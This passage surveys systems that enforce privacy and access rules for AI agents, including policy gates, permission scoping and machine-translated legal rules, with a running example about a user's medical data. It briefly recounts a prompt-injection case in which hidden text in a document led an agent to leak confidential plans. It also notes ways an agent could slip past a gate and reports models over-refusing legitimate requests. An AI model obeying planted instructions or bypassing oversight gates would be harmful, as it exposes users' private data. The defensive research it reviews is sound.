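FORGE blocks the email. The policy does not depend on the email's wording, so it stops a vague hint as reliably as the word "diabetes", and would also stop an email that said only that Alice is away on Tuesday. It would stop every later email to Acme too, for as long as the letter stays in the model's message history. But if the agent had learned of the session from Alice's calendar, the policy would have let the email through, because a calendar is not a medical file.

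A gate can only block actions, so it could not enforce Rule 4, which requires the agent to send Dr Khan the diagnosis, because the agent might never propose to send it. At most, the gate can block other actions until the agent does what the rule requires. For example, in a demonstration with a coding agent, Palumbo and colleagues used a rule that blocked further edits after 1,000 lines of changes without a security scan. Their policies have no built-in notion of time, so FORGE checks only what a rule requires at the moment of the call, much like weak compliance.

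### What happens after a refusal

When FORGE blocks a call, it sends the agent a message with the reason and usually a suggestion. The agent can then try something else, and FORGE checks the new attempt in the same way.

Palumbo and colleagues demonstrate this with OpenClaw, a personal agent that talks to different people but keeps one shared memory. Something its user, Alex, mentions in private could therefore come out when his manager asks about a meeting. The researchers divided OpenClaw into four agents with separate memories, one each for Alex, his manager, his project team and a client. Their policy allows queries in only four of the twelve possible directions between agents.

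The manager's agent may ask Alex's personal agent whether he is free this week. In the demonstration, the personal agent's first draft mentioned doctor's appointments, dinner with his parents and stress about a failed pitch. The policy forbids giving the manager reasons for Alex's absence, but Datalog cannot recognise a reason in a sentence, so the rule calls a language model to judge the text. The model found reasons, and FORGE blocked the draft. On its second attempt, the personal agent could see the rejected draft and the explanation but not Alex's records, so it had no new details to reveal. It sent a reply containing only times.

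A rule like this would let Alice's agent tell Acme that she is away on Tuesday without saying why. But the language model may miss a cleverly worded reason. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that each miss is a privacy breach, and that nobody knows how often one would happen under attack. Another rule in the demonstration lets the client see project data only after a vice-president has approved it. FORGE checks this rule against recorded events, so an agent cannot get round it by rephrasing.

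### Violations prevented and tasks lost

The main tests compared agents with and without FORGE:

| Test | Violations without FORGE | Violations with FORGE | Tasks completed without FORGE | Tasks completed with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret files, GPT-4.1-mini | 5 leaks in 5 attacks | none | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Drug-safety research, GPT-4.1 | 40 unauthorised queries | none | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
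| Airline customer service, three models | not the main measure | not the main measure | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail customer service, three models | not the main measure | not the main measure | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| AgentDojo (prompt injection), GPT-4o | 14.1% of attacks succeeded | 0.9% | 83.7% | 62.5% |

In the test with secret files, the agent without FORGE worked under written instructions not to leak anything. But a document contained hidden text that supposedly authorised a compliance audit, and the agent sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker every time. The drug-safety agents needed a supervisor's approval before they queried a database. The database is public, so this test is better evidence about following procedures than about protecting privacy.

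The customer-service agents had the company's rules in their instructions both with and without FORGE. FORGE probably helped because agents could correct their mistakes after it blocked a call. The effect varied between models. In the airline test, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 63.0 to 77.5 per cent with FORGE, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell slightly. Success is also a poor measure of compliance. In 17 retail trials without FORGE, the agent looked up product information before checking the customer's identity, which the rules forbid, but 13 of these trials received full marks.

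AgentDojo shows most clearly how enforcement can reduce task completion. The agent failed about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete, so Palumbo and colleagues' claim that FORGE preserves task success does not hold there. The policy in the table checks where the details of each action came from, for example whether the user supplied the recipient's address. A stricter policy, which blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content, reduced successful attacks to 0.6 per cent, but the agent completed only 33.2 per cent of its tasks. Alice's policy resembles the stricter one, because a single medical letter affects everything the agent later sends to Acme.

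In the test with secret files, the average time per task rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds, depending on the policy. Most of the delay probably comes from the agent trying again after a refusal, since the check itself took less than a millisecond in the customer-service tests.

### Generalising one approval

FORGE needs a policy before the agent starts. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a gate that builds much of its policy from the user's approvals. It works with tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface that leaves permissions to the application running the agent. Such applications often ask the user to allow a tool once or always. If Alice always allows the file-reading tool so that her agent can read her bookings, the agent can also read her medical letters. In a questionnaire before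 the paper's user study, 13 of 16 participants said they chose "always allow" just to dismiss the prompts.

ConLeash describes each call by four properties and ranks their values from narrow to broad:

| Property | Example of a narrow value | Example of a broader value |
|---|---|---|
| Where the information comes from | one file | its folder, then the whole computer |
| Where it goes | the internal network | the public internet |
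| Sensitivity | non-sensitive data only | sensitive data as well |
| Effects | reading | reading and writing |

An approval covers a later call if the call is no broader on any of the four. When ConLeash asks Alice about a call, it offers several scopes, such as this file, this folder or a larger part of the computer. Suppose her agent wants to read `june.txt` in her bookings folder, and she always allows reading non-sensitive files in that folder. Four later calls then give these results:

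| Later call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read `july.txt` in the same folder | allow | within the approval |
| Read a letter in her medical folder | ask Alice | different folder and sensitive data |
| Delete `june.txt` | ask Alice | new effect |
| Email `june.txt` to the restaurant | ask Alice | new destination and effect |

ARIEL, the system by Flemings and colleagues, also extends approvals along rankings, but a language model produces those rankings and the extension is automatic. ConLeash uses a fixed ranking and lets Alice decide how far each approval extends. ConLeash's approach seems safer, though it gives her more to read at each prompt.

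Soufflé makes the decision here too. It finds the narrowest existing rules that cover the call. If they all allow it or all deny it, ConLeash follows them. If they conflict, or if no rule covers the call, ConLeash asks Alice. She can also state prohibitions that no approval can override.

A language model supplies the description behind this decision but does not make the decision. It reads the tool's documentation and the details of the call, and classifies the locations, sensitivity and effects. If it wrongly classifies a medical letter as an ordinary file in the bookings folder, ConLeash may let the agent read the letter without asking. A separate set of rules tracks sensitive data from one call to the next, and ConLeash uses the stricter label when the rules and the model disagree.

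The ranking also makes only coarse privacy distinctions. Northside and Acme are both on the public internet, so permission to email one would also allow emailing the other unless the permission names a recipient. ConLeash can add this condition, and does so in its email prompts.

### The effect on prompts

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls that a language model generated and the researchers reviewed. ConLeash allowed 98.3 per cent of the harmless calls and caught 99.4 per cent of those it should have blocked or asked about. But the researchers obtained the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own decision procedure, so the test mainly shows that the language model classifies calls consistently, not that people would want a prompt at those points.

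They also replayed 50 real sessions from six software developers. By ConLeash's definition, 291 calls went beyond what the developer had approved, and ConLeash detected 278 of them. Ordinary "always allow" permissions detected none. Claude Code's Auto mode, in which a language model judges whether a call is risky, detected six, although Li and colleagues acknowledge that it has a different purpose.

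In the user study, 41.9 per cent of tool calls needed no prompt because an earlier approval covered them. Participants chose "always allow" in 46.3 per cent of their decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3 per cent with ordinary prompts, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. But the 41.9 per cent is not a reduction compared with ordinary prompts. An ordinary "always allow" stops all further prompts about a tool, so someone who uses it freely would probably see more prompts with ConLeash, but would also have more control over what the agent can do.

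Li and colleagues report an overhead of 8.2 milliseconds per call, but this covers only Soufflé's reasoning. The language model's classification takes another 4.69 seconds. They hope to avoid this delay mostly by preparing classifications in advance and storing them.

### Correct relative to the policy

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that if the policy derives a denial for an action, the action never happens, but this holds only if the action passes through the gate. FORGE intercepts an agent's tool calls and the usual ways of sending web requests, but a program that opens a raw network connection can bypass it. In the AgentDojo tests, FORGE also did not check the agent's final answers. Once the researchers discounted attempts that FORGE had blocked, 0.2 per cent of attacks succeeded, and in all of these the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its answer. If someone at Acme were chatting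 with Alice's agent directly, the agent could likewise reveal her diagnosis in its answer. To prevent this, its designer would have to send every reply through the gate, as in the OpenClaw demonstration.

The recorded facts also have to be correct. If nobody has listed the Northside letter as a medical file, line 2 of the derivation is missing, and FORGE has no basis for blocking the email. ConLeash has the same weakness, and Li and colleagues say its guarantees depend on how accurately it describes each call.

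Even with complete coverage and correct facts, a gate enforces only the rules written into its policy. The customer-service rules allowed agents only one tool call at a time, but the Datalog policy left this rule out. Airline agents broke it in 34.5 per cent of their tool-using turns without FORGE and 34.0 per cent with it.

### Are gated agents explicit ethical agents?

Moor's criterion is easier to apply to the agent by Xu and colleagues, because the same program holds the requirements and chooses the response. Its plans raise the same doubt as the Delft agents' plans, but a verifier can inspect its beliefs to check why it made a choice. Under the test by Dyrkolbotn and colleagues, however, it would count as an implicit agent if anyone proved that it will always behave well.

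In FORGE, the language model that chooses an action does not necessarily represent the rule. The gate reasons from the rule but never proposes an action, so neither component meets the criterion alone. The combined system has a better claim to meeting it, because it stores Alice's requirements as statements and can cite them when it refuses.

But the case for calling the system an explicit ethical agent rests only on its refusals. If the policy permits three different replies to Acme, the gate doesn't affect which one the agent sends, even if one is much more considerate than the others. The case is somewhat stronger when the agent receives the reason for a refusal and tries again, as Alex's agent did, because the rule then influences what the agent proposes. It therefore seems fair to call the combined system an explicit ethical agent in a narrow sense, but not the language model inside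 it, which could send Acme Alice's diagnosis if she ran it without the gate.

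## Turning laws and plain language into rules

Somebody has to translate a law, a company handbook or a person's own words into the policy that a gate enforces. DeYoung and colleagues did this by hand for two American laws. In 2026 several groups tested whether language models could do it.

### One sentence, two rules

Suppose Alice tells her agent, "Don't tell anyone at Acme about my health unless it's an emergency." Whoever turns this into a rule has to decide four things:

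- Which predicates to use. "Anyone at Acme" and "about my health" have to become conditions that the agent can check, such as `worksFor(R, acme)` and `health(T)`. The translator must decide whether Tuesday's appointment counts as health information.
- How far each part reaches. An emergency could be any emergency, including a fire at the office, or only a medical emergency of Alice's.
- What the exception does. "Unless" may only lift the prohibition, or it may also permit the agent to share the information.
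- What happens when no rule applies, which is the choice between default-deny and default-allow.

Two translations that differ only in the effect of the exception are:

```
Version A:
F send(agent, R, alice, T)  ←  worksFor(R, acme), health(T), not emergency(alice)

Version B:
F send(agent, R, alice, T)  ←  worksFor(R, acme), health(T), not emergency(alice)
P send(agent, R, alice, T)  ←  worksFor(R, acme), health(T), emergency(alice)
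```

Alice collapses at her desk, and Acme's first-aider asks Alice's agent whether she has a medical condition. The prohibition no longer applies in either version. Under Version B, the agent derives a permission and answers that she has diabetes. Under Version A, it can derive neither a prohibition nor a permission, so with default-deny it refuses.

Both versions are defensible. Version A adds nothing to Alice's words, which only restrict the agent. Version B is closer to what most people would mean by them, but it also lets the agent tell Acme's marketing department about her diabetes while she is lying on the floor. The two versions would give the same answer under default-allow, so nobody can judge the translation without knowing the default.

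Lawyers routinely fill such gaps, often without noticing. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, studied this using clauses from real non-disclosure agreements, each paired with a statement that may or may not follow from it. An existing dataset had labelled the pairs according to a normal legal reading. The researchers relabelled them by strict logic, under which a statement follows only if the clause cannot be true while the statement is false. In 89 pairs, the statement had originally been labelled as following from the clause or contradicting it, but by strict logic it did neither.

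One clause lets the recipient of confidential information use it only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. A lawyer may conclude that the recipient cannot use it for purposes not stated in the agreement, but this follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Two annotators agreed on 81 per cent of the labels and disagreed mostly about whether a statement followed from the text or needed a further assumption. Language models that judged the text directly tended to add such assumptions. This is risky when translating text into rules, because the assumption becomes part of the rule.

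### Formalising the GDPR with five agents

Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, used language models to translate articles of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. One agent drafts and four others check its work:

1. The drafter receives an article and writes a story of 200 to 300 words that ends in a yes-or-no legal question. It also writes a rule for the article and a list of facts from the story.
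2. An ordinary program applies the rule to the facts and computes the answer.
3. The four checking agents each give a score from 0 to 100. They assess whether the story fits the article, whether the rule is well formed, whether the answer follows, and whether the rule captures the law.
4. The drafter revises its work in response to their comments until the average score passes 70.
5. People review the results.

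Each rule consists of conditions and exceptions. An exception always defeats the rule, and any fact that is not on the list counts as not established. The rule for the right to move one's data to another service is:

```
Right to data portability (Article 20)
    all of:   the person asks for the transfer
              the data are about that person
              the processing rests on consent or a contract
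              the processing is automated
    except:   the transfer harms other people's rights
```

In the story for this rule, Sofia wants her fitness app to send her data to a competitor, but the company offers only screenshots or PDF summaries. The program correctly concludes that she has the right to this transfer. The drafter kept the company's refusal, which is a separate matter, out of the rule.

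Four hundred drafts passed the threshold. Six reviewers chose 120 of the clearest, sorted them into good and bad cases, and passed them to a legal expert for a second review. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many were good, so the study has no accuracy rate. Choosing clear cases would probably have made any such rate too high. Each reviewer also worked on different drafts, so the study can't show how often they would have agreed. The threshold is weak too, since a draft with full marks from three checkers and zero from the legal one would average 75 and pass.

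One of the bad cases closely resembles Alice's. SteelForm, a German manufacturer, hires an occupational health provider to examine its machine operators. The GDPR lets health professionals process medical data for this purpose. SteelForm's personnel department then asks for the underlying data, including anxiety scores and medication use. The drafted rule applied the medical exception to the whole programme, so it also allowed the personnel department to have the data. In Nissenbaum's terms, the rule omitted the recipient. An agent following this rule could pass Alice's diagnosis from an examining doctor to Acme and record the transfer as lawful.

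The reviewers found several other kinds of error:

- A rule made an identity check a condition of the right to data portability. Someone whose identity the company had not yet checked therefore had no right at all, when the company should only have waited before sending the data.
- A company planned to replace an unticked consent box with a pre-ticked one, which the GDPR does not allow. The list of facts described the old design, so the program could approve the new one.
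- A rule required proof that each of eight exceptions did not apply, although the law assumes this until someone shows otherwise.
- The agent sometimes extracted no facts, so that the program could not answer yes where the expected answer was no.

Most of these rules ran without trouble, but some gave the right answer for the wrong reason. The method worked best on articles with explicit conditions, such as the article on data portability. It did worse on absolute rights, narrow exceptions, and duties that a company breaks by failing to act.

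### From a company's handbook to code

Organisations also have their own access rules, such as which staff may read which files. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a tool that turns these into Rego, the language of a widely used policy checker called Open Policy Agent. A language model first decides whether a statement is an access rule, replaces pronouns with the words they stand for, and splits compound statements. It then extracts up to six parts: the decision (allow or deny), subject, action, resource, condition and purpose. The tool compares these parts with a list of values that the organisation uses, and the model turns them into code that denies any request that the rules don't allow. Other programs check the code's style, compile it and run tests.

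The researchers tried the tool on 485 access control statements from earlier research:

| Stage | Statements |
|---|---|
| In the test set | 485 |
| Accepted as access rules | 389 |
| Compiled into working code | 371 |
| Passed a test in which the code should allow access | 305 |
| Passed a test in which the code should refuse access | 367 |

The headline compile rate of 95.3 per cent covers only the accepted statements. The tool produced code that passed the first test for 63 per cent of all 485 statements. The second test is easy to pass, because default-deny code that never allows anything would always pass it.

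The tool derives the tests from the same six parts as the code. Suppose Alice's clinic has the rule "Nurses may read the test results of patients they are treating", and the model fails to extract the condition about treatment. The code then lets every nurse read Alice's results. The first test checks that a nurse can read them, the second checks that a receptionist cannot, and the code passes both. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most failures of the first test to the test generator rather than the code, and they plan to separate test generation from code generation.

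*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes an improved version, which produced code that compiled and passed the style check and both tests for 50.3 per cent of 372 statements. The same language model given a single prompt did so for 15.3 per cent. Most of the gap arose because the single prompt yielded code for only 77 statements. On those 77, the improved version succeeded for 90.9 per cent and the single prompt for 74.0 per cent.

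The new version makes the tests even less independent. If the code contains a condition that the first test does not meet, the tool adds the missing value to the test. A rule could therefore pass with a condition that is not in the original text.

### Code that runs and rules that are right

Compiling and passing tests show that a rule is usable. Whether it has the same meaning as the text is a separate question, and Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy state that their measure of correctness does not cover it. They list four errors that a compiler does not detect:

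- The code drops a condition, such as "for their team".
- It gives access to a whole role when the text refers to one person, so "the assigned nurse" becomes any nurse.
- It contains no active rule for something the text forbids.
- It has no default refusal, so another program may treat a missing answer as permission.

Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, report that checks on the structure of rules rarely find errors of meaning. In 120 correct rules, they replaced the item that someone may see with a broader one, such as the whole patient record instead of the patient's medical identifier. The checks caught only 11 of these changes, because a rule can name the wrong item and still be well formed.

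Their alternative is back-translation, in which a program writes each rule as an English sentence and a language model judges whether the original text states that rule. This method caught 109 of the 120 changes and wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the unchanged permissions. On the output of their own translation system, the full check sent 75 of 714 sentences to a person for review and found 26 of the 31 real errors. In three of the five errors it missed, the translation had lost a condition.

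The program that enforces the rules can also change their effect. Habib and colleagues exported their rules to an enforcement program that cannot check conditions, which made 98 of 715 permissions broader than the text. They recommend leaving such permissions out of the export and having the application check them.

A solver can make part of the comparison exact. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), a language model translates a law into logic, the result back into English, and the English into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. In a test on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, when a rule failed this check, its meaning had probably changed in translation. But Amrollahi and colleagues point out that passing the check doesn't guarantee a faithful translation. For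 example, both translations of Alice's sentence into logic could come out as Version A when she meant Version B.

Independent answers provide a better test, and they exist for tax forms. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models turn tax forms and their instructions into programs, with one function for each box. They ran these programs on tax returns with known results, and the model rewrote any function that gave a wrong value. On a separate test set of 51 returns that accountants had prepared, the final program was correct on all of them with OpenAI's GPT-6 and on 85 per cent with Claude Opus 5.5.

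Privacy rules rarely come with worked answers like these. Alice could supply some by deciding a few dozen example requests herself before she sees the rule, much as ARIEL's users did. If the rule gives a different answer from hers, either the translation is wrong or her sentence did not express what she wanted.

### A gate in front of the documents

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a language model has to decide who may receive a document, rather than translate a rule that someone has already written. An assistant built on a language model answers questions from an organisation's files, and a gate between the assistant and the files lets through only documents that the person asking may see. FORGE instead lets the model read a letter and then restricts what the model does next.

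Each document has a label, and two of its fields affect the decision. One is a sensitivity level, such as public, financial or clinical. The other is a list of the roles that may receive the document, such as doctor or nurse. A person or body called the policy authority sets the rules, and also records which people each member of staff is responsible for. For each request, the gate makes four checks:

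1. Does the requester have an active role?
2. Is that role valid in the context in which they are acting? A doctor doing administrative work cannot use the doctor role, for example.
3. Is the role on the document's list?
4. If the document is about a person and its level requires a connection with that person, has the authority recorded one?

The gate releases the document only if it passes every check. If Alice's blood test were in such a system with doctors and nurses on its list, her own doctor could read it, but a doctor with no connection to her could not. The gate does not process the text of the document or the wording of the request, so neither can influence its decision. One drawback is that the gate releases or withholds each document as a whole, so a billing clerk who needs a code from a medical record gets either the diagnosis too or nothing.

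The researchers invented a clinic with 105 documents of 21 types and 24 staff and patients. They wrote the labels by hand, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the documents to fit them. If each person requests each document, there are 2,520 possible transfers. The policy permits 259 of them and forbids the other 2,261. The gate's decision matched the policy every time, which confirms that the researchers programmed it correctly.

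### When models write the labels

Labelling thousands of documents by hand is slow, so an organisation may want to use a language model instead. Thornton and colleagues tested this with seven configurations, made up of six models, one of which they ran at two settings. They gave each model a document's title, type, subject and full text, and the possible levels and roles. They also gave it general guidance, such as that clinical records go to clinical staff and that it should permit as few roles as necessary. The gate then used the model's labels instead of the researchers'.

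The last column comes from repeating the labelling five times with identical requests:

| Configuration | Level matches | Recipient list matches | Wrongly released | Wrongly refused | Decisions that changed over five labellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without extended thinking | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
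| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

Every configuration made the policy worse, but the match rates are a poor measure of how much. GPT-5.4 matched the fewest recipient lists but also wrongly released the fewest documents. A list counts as wrong if it differs by even one role, but an extra role matters only if someone in that role also has a recorded connection to the patient. Habib and colleagues found a similar gap in their test, where only 44.5 per cent of the translations matched an annotator's version exactly but 95.7 per cent were faithful to the text. GPT-5.4's main weakness was that it refused too many legitimate requests, 100 of 259.

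The high scores for sensitivity levels are also less impressive than they look, because the models were given each document's type and the level never varied within 19 of the 21 types. A table that gave each type its usual level would have been right for 100 of the 105 documents, more than any of the models.

Mistakes about the level were also unlikely to cause harm. The gate uses the level only to decide whether to require a recorded connection, which it does for five of the seven levels. Mistaking a clinical record for a financial one therefore doesn't change the gate's decision. When the researchers corrected one field at a time, they traced every wrongful release to the recipient list, but the gate's design made that result likely.

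The changes between labellings are harder to dismiss, because they do not depend on whether the researchers' labels were right. With Claude Opus 4.8, wrongful releases ranged from 34 to 57, depending on which of the five sets of labels the clinic kept. Taking the majority label for each document hardly helped. It led to 33 wrongful releases with Opus and 66 with Sonnet 5, which was more than in any single Sonnet run.

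The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the OpenAI models where they could, but ran the Anthropic models at their default settings, which may include some randomness. The table therefore does not show that OpenAI's models are inherently more consistent than Anthropic's.

### Disclosures that went to court

Thornton and colleagues also tested the seven configurations on 214 disclosures from real court cases about HIPAA. This test had no gate or labels. The models judged directly from the facts of each case whether HIPAA permitted the disclosure, prohibited it or did not apply.

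The most accurate configuration, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with the courts in 87.8 per cent of cases. But HIPAA prohibited only 20 of the disclosures, and GPT-5.4-mini judged 11 of these to be permitted. A model that missed all 20 and got everything else right would have scored 90.7 per cent, so overall accuracy is almost useless for judging how a model handles the cases that matter most for privacy. Twenty cases are also too few to estimate precisely how often a model misses a prohibited disclosure, and each configuration judged each case only once.

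### Does a document show who should receive it?

Thornton and colleagues explain their results by arguing that a document's content does not determine who ought to receive it. A reader can tell that a blood test result is clinical, but not whether a particular clinic lets nurses see it. On their view, someone with authority has to decide that, and reading the document more skillfully cannot replace the decision.

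Larger models were not consistently better at matching the recipient lists, as one would expect if the documents lacked the necessary information. But with the same instructions, GPT-5.4-mini matched 80 per cent of the lists and GPT-5.4 matched 23 per cent. The document and the guidance together must therefore have contained much of the answer, and the models seem to have differed in how they interpreted a vague instruction to permit as few roles as necessary.

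The court cases support the explanation less than the researchers suggest. In those cases, a law already existed and the models had the facts, so they made mistakes because they failed to apply the law, not because they lacked a rule.

The study also did not give the models the clinic's complete policy. With a page of rules listing the permitted roles for each type of document, the models might have copied them almost perfectly. The results therefore support only the narrower conclusion that a model cannot reliably guess a norm it has not been given. This still matters in practice, because some organisations may ask a model to label their files without such a policy. The experiment did not include newer models such as GPT-6, but even a more capable model could not know which roles to permit if the organisation had not decided.

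The main limitation, which Thornton and colleagues acknowledge, is that the study treated one annotator's labels as the correct answers. Another records officer might have chosen different recipients for many of the documents, and the study cannot separate such disagreement from a model's mistakes. The guidance also described patients as people who "may receive public materials", so a model that let patients read their own test results may have lost marks for a reasonable choice.

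The documents were synthetic and came from one imaginary clinic. Real records are messier, and a school or a bank would have different roles and norms. All 2,520 transfers depend on the same 105 labels, so one wrong label can cause several wrong decisions. The finding that labels change between runs doesn't depend on the single annotator, but the other limitations still apply to it. A person who labelled the same files five times might also be inconsistent, and the researchers want future work to compare the models' consistency with people's.

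They recommend that a language model draft the description of each document and that an accountable person decide who may receive it. They have not tested this arrangement, but it suits Alice's agent well. A model could identify which of her letters contain health information, which somebody had to supply to FORGE, and Alice could decide once who may have such letters. An organisation may not need much longer, since the invented clinic used only nine different recipient lists for its 105 documents.

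## What rules leave out of ethical judgement

Alice's agent can do the wrong thing even if her rules match exactly what she meant, the stored facts are correct and the gate checks every action. A rule may use words whose meaning has no fixed boundary, no list of exceptions is complete, norms change, and a norm may be unjust from the start. Most of these problems also affect an agent in which a language model judges each case without fixed rules, although the four problems have led some people to prefer such an agent.

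### Words without a fixed boundary

Rule 4 requires Alice's agent to give an emergency doctor whatever information the doctor needs to treat her. The program represents this as `needs(R, T)`, which is either true or false. Dr Khan clearly needs to know about Alice's diabetes if she is unconscious, and clearly does not if she has only come back for an umbrella. If she has cut her foot, the meaning of "needs" does not determine whether he needs to know. A careful doctor would like to know, because diabetes can slow healing, but he could clean and stitch the wound without knowing. Privacy laws contain many words like "needs", including "necessary", "reasonable" and "legitimate".

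In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) illustrated this problem with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. He thought the rule plainly forbids a car, but saw room for doubt about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. A general word has a core of standard cases, where it clearly applies, and a penumbra of debatable ones, where someone has to decide on other grounds, such as the rule's purpose. Hart later called this feature of legal language its open texture, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

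A programmer can define a word by exact criteria so that the program applies it without doubt, but the criteria may still be wrong. Teaching notes on Hart from Pomona College imagine judges who notice that every past case concerned something with four wheels that moved on land under its own power. If the judges made this the definition of a vehicle, a ban on vehicles in the park would allow helicopters and exclude large battery-powered toy cars. Alice's programmer could define "needs" as "appears on the hospital's admission form". The program could then answer every request, but the form might include her religion and leave out a rare allergy.

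The best reply is that a program does not need an answer for every case. It can apply the rules to standard cases, then mark a borderline condition as unknown and ask a person, much as Garg and colleagues' audit program does. Hart would probably have agreed, since he thought rules worked well in standard cases.

His American critic Lon Fuller did not accept even that. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagined that local patriots wanted to put a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. Schauer (2008) points out in *Vehicles in the Park* that anyone would ordinarily call the truck a vehicle, so Fuller was challenging the idea that language alone determines a rule's core. Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered the truck without considering the rule's purpose. For him, interpreting a law means looking for the aims of whole provisions, not the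 standard meanings of single words.

Alice could easily meet a case like the truck. Rule 2 forbids her agent from sending her employer anything about her health. Suppose she applies to Acme for extra breaks to test her blood sugar, and tells her agent to send the personnel office whatever the application requires. Acme is certainly her employer and her diagnosis is certainly health data, so the agent has no unknown condition to ask her about. It refuses to send the diagnosis, and her application fails because of a rule she wrote to protect herself at work. Storing a purpose with each rule would help a person review the refusal, but deciding whether a disclosure serves that purpose takes the kind of judgement the rule was supposed to replace.

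### Exceptions that nobody listed

Alice could add an exception for applications she makes herself, which is easy with defeasible rules once someone has thought of it. But Acme's canteen asks about dietary needs before a staff dinner, and later the travel office asks whether she will be carrying needles on a flight. She would probably want her agent to answer these questions, though she is unlikely to have foreseen them.

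Moral particularists, such as the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, think such lists fail for a deeper reason. They hold that the same consideration can count for an act in one case and against it in another. In Dancy's example, having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but that reason disappears if the borrower discovers that the lender stole it from a library. The fact that a recipient would treat Alice differently is a reason to tell the clinic, which would adjust her medicines, but a reason not to tell Acme, which might pass her over for promotion. A program that gives this consideration a fixed weight will get one of the cases wrong.

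Generalists, who believe that ethics has principles, reply that the consideration must be described more fully. They would say, for example, that people should return books to their rightful owners, and that being treated *better* is always a reason for telling the company. A particularist can then look for a case in which the consideration, even under its new description, counts the other way. If Acme gave Alice lighter work out of pity, for instance, she might count that against telling the company, even if her manager thought he was treating her better. The two sides disagree about whether this process ever ends.

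A practical agent may not need a principle that covers every case. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* describes a program that learned a decision principle from particular cases involving several prima facie duties, duties that hold unless a weightier one conflicts with them. The researchers used a common type of dilemma in which ethicists have clear intuitions about the right action. Their work suggests that a principle can be good enough for one familiar type of decision, though it does not refute particularism, because a new case could still reverse the weight of a duty. An agent that handles bookings and correspondence receives the same few types of request repeatedly, so it may be able to rely on such principles.

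This reply assumes that the agent can recognise an unusual request, but a rule-based agent can detect only what its predicates describe. If its vocabulary has a term for Acme's staff but none for a canteen, it cannot distinguish the question about dietary needs from any other request from Acme for health data.

### When norms change

A correct privacy rule can become wrong when circumstances change, even if its wording stays the same. Tschantz and Nissenbaum consider an online discussion board for a class, with software that blocks any information flow that conflicts with the norms of education. They ask how such a system could adapt when teaching changes, for instance with the arrival of massive open online courses. Suppose the software lets classmates read one another's posts, and Alice mentions her diabetes to explain why she missed an evening class. She has 30 classmates and knows most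 of them. If the college then opens the course to the public and 50,000 strangers enrol, the software shows them her post because they are now her classmates.

Temporal logic does not by itself account for changing norms, because the policy stays the same throughout the history. Tschantz and Nissenbaum planned to model "norm drift" with ideas from temporal logic. They also argue that privacy norms vary between nations and cultures because societies have different structures and their contexts serve different functions and values, not because privacy is a mere preference, as some sceptics think. If they are right, someone maintaining a policy can watch for causes of change, such as a new way of teaching.

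Many new information flows break no explicit norm because none covers them. Nissenbaum (2015) argues in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* that explicit norms probably cover only a fraction of the flows in daily life. Courts and hospitals have many rules about information, but shopping malls and beauty parlours have few. She also argues that breaking an established norm isn't always bad, since some norms arose only from the limits of older technology. If a clinic's rules required it to send test results by post, an agent that followed them would delay an urgent warning about Alice's blood sugar.

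Explicit rules are at least easy to update. A maintainer can find the rule about classmates, see when someone last reviewed it and replace it, and the change takes effect at once. The agent could flag a rule for review when the facts behind it change sharply, such as when a class grows from 30 people to 50,000. But someone has to think of adding that check, and a program that follows an outdated rule produces no error message. Complaints may be the best warning, since in Nissenbaum's theory surprise and indignation are signs that a flow of information has probably broken a norm.

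### Following an unjust norm

Suppose that doctors in Alice's country customarily name the illness on the sick note that goes to a patient's employer. A faithful formalisation of this norm would permit the clinic to tell Acme that she has diabetes. The flow would conform to an established norm, but Nissenbaum's theory also asks whether the norm deserves to be followed. When a new flow challenges an established one, she compares them in three layers:

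1. How does each flow affect the interests of the people involved, including their relative power?
2. How does each flow serve general moral and political values, such as fairness, autonomy and freedom from discrimination?
3. How does each flow serve the ends and values of its own context? In health care, these include curing and preventing disease, patient autonomy and equal access.

The new flow here would be a note saying only that Alice was unfit for work. Acme would lose some information that might help it plan, but Alice would be less likely to lose a promotion. The note would also be fairer to people with chronic illnesses, whom the present custom harms most. The third layer adds the concern that people may avoid seeing a doctor if their employer will learn the result. Nissenbaum argues this about access to medical records. If lax rules keep patients from diagnosis and treatment, other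 people suffer too, and health care fails at its purpose. She compares this to the secret ballot, which protects voters from intimidation but also protects democracy, because an election is supposed to reflect citizens' own preferences.

Barth and colleagues' logic can establish whether the clinic followed the custom but not whether the custom discourages people from seeing a doctor.

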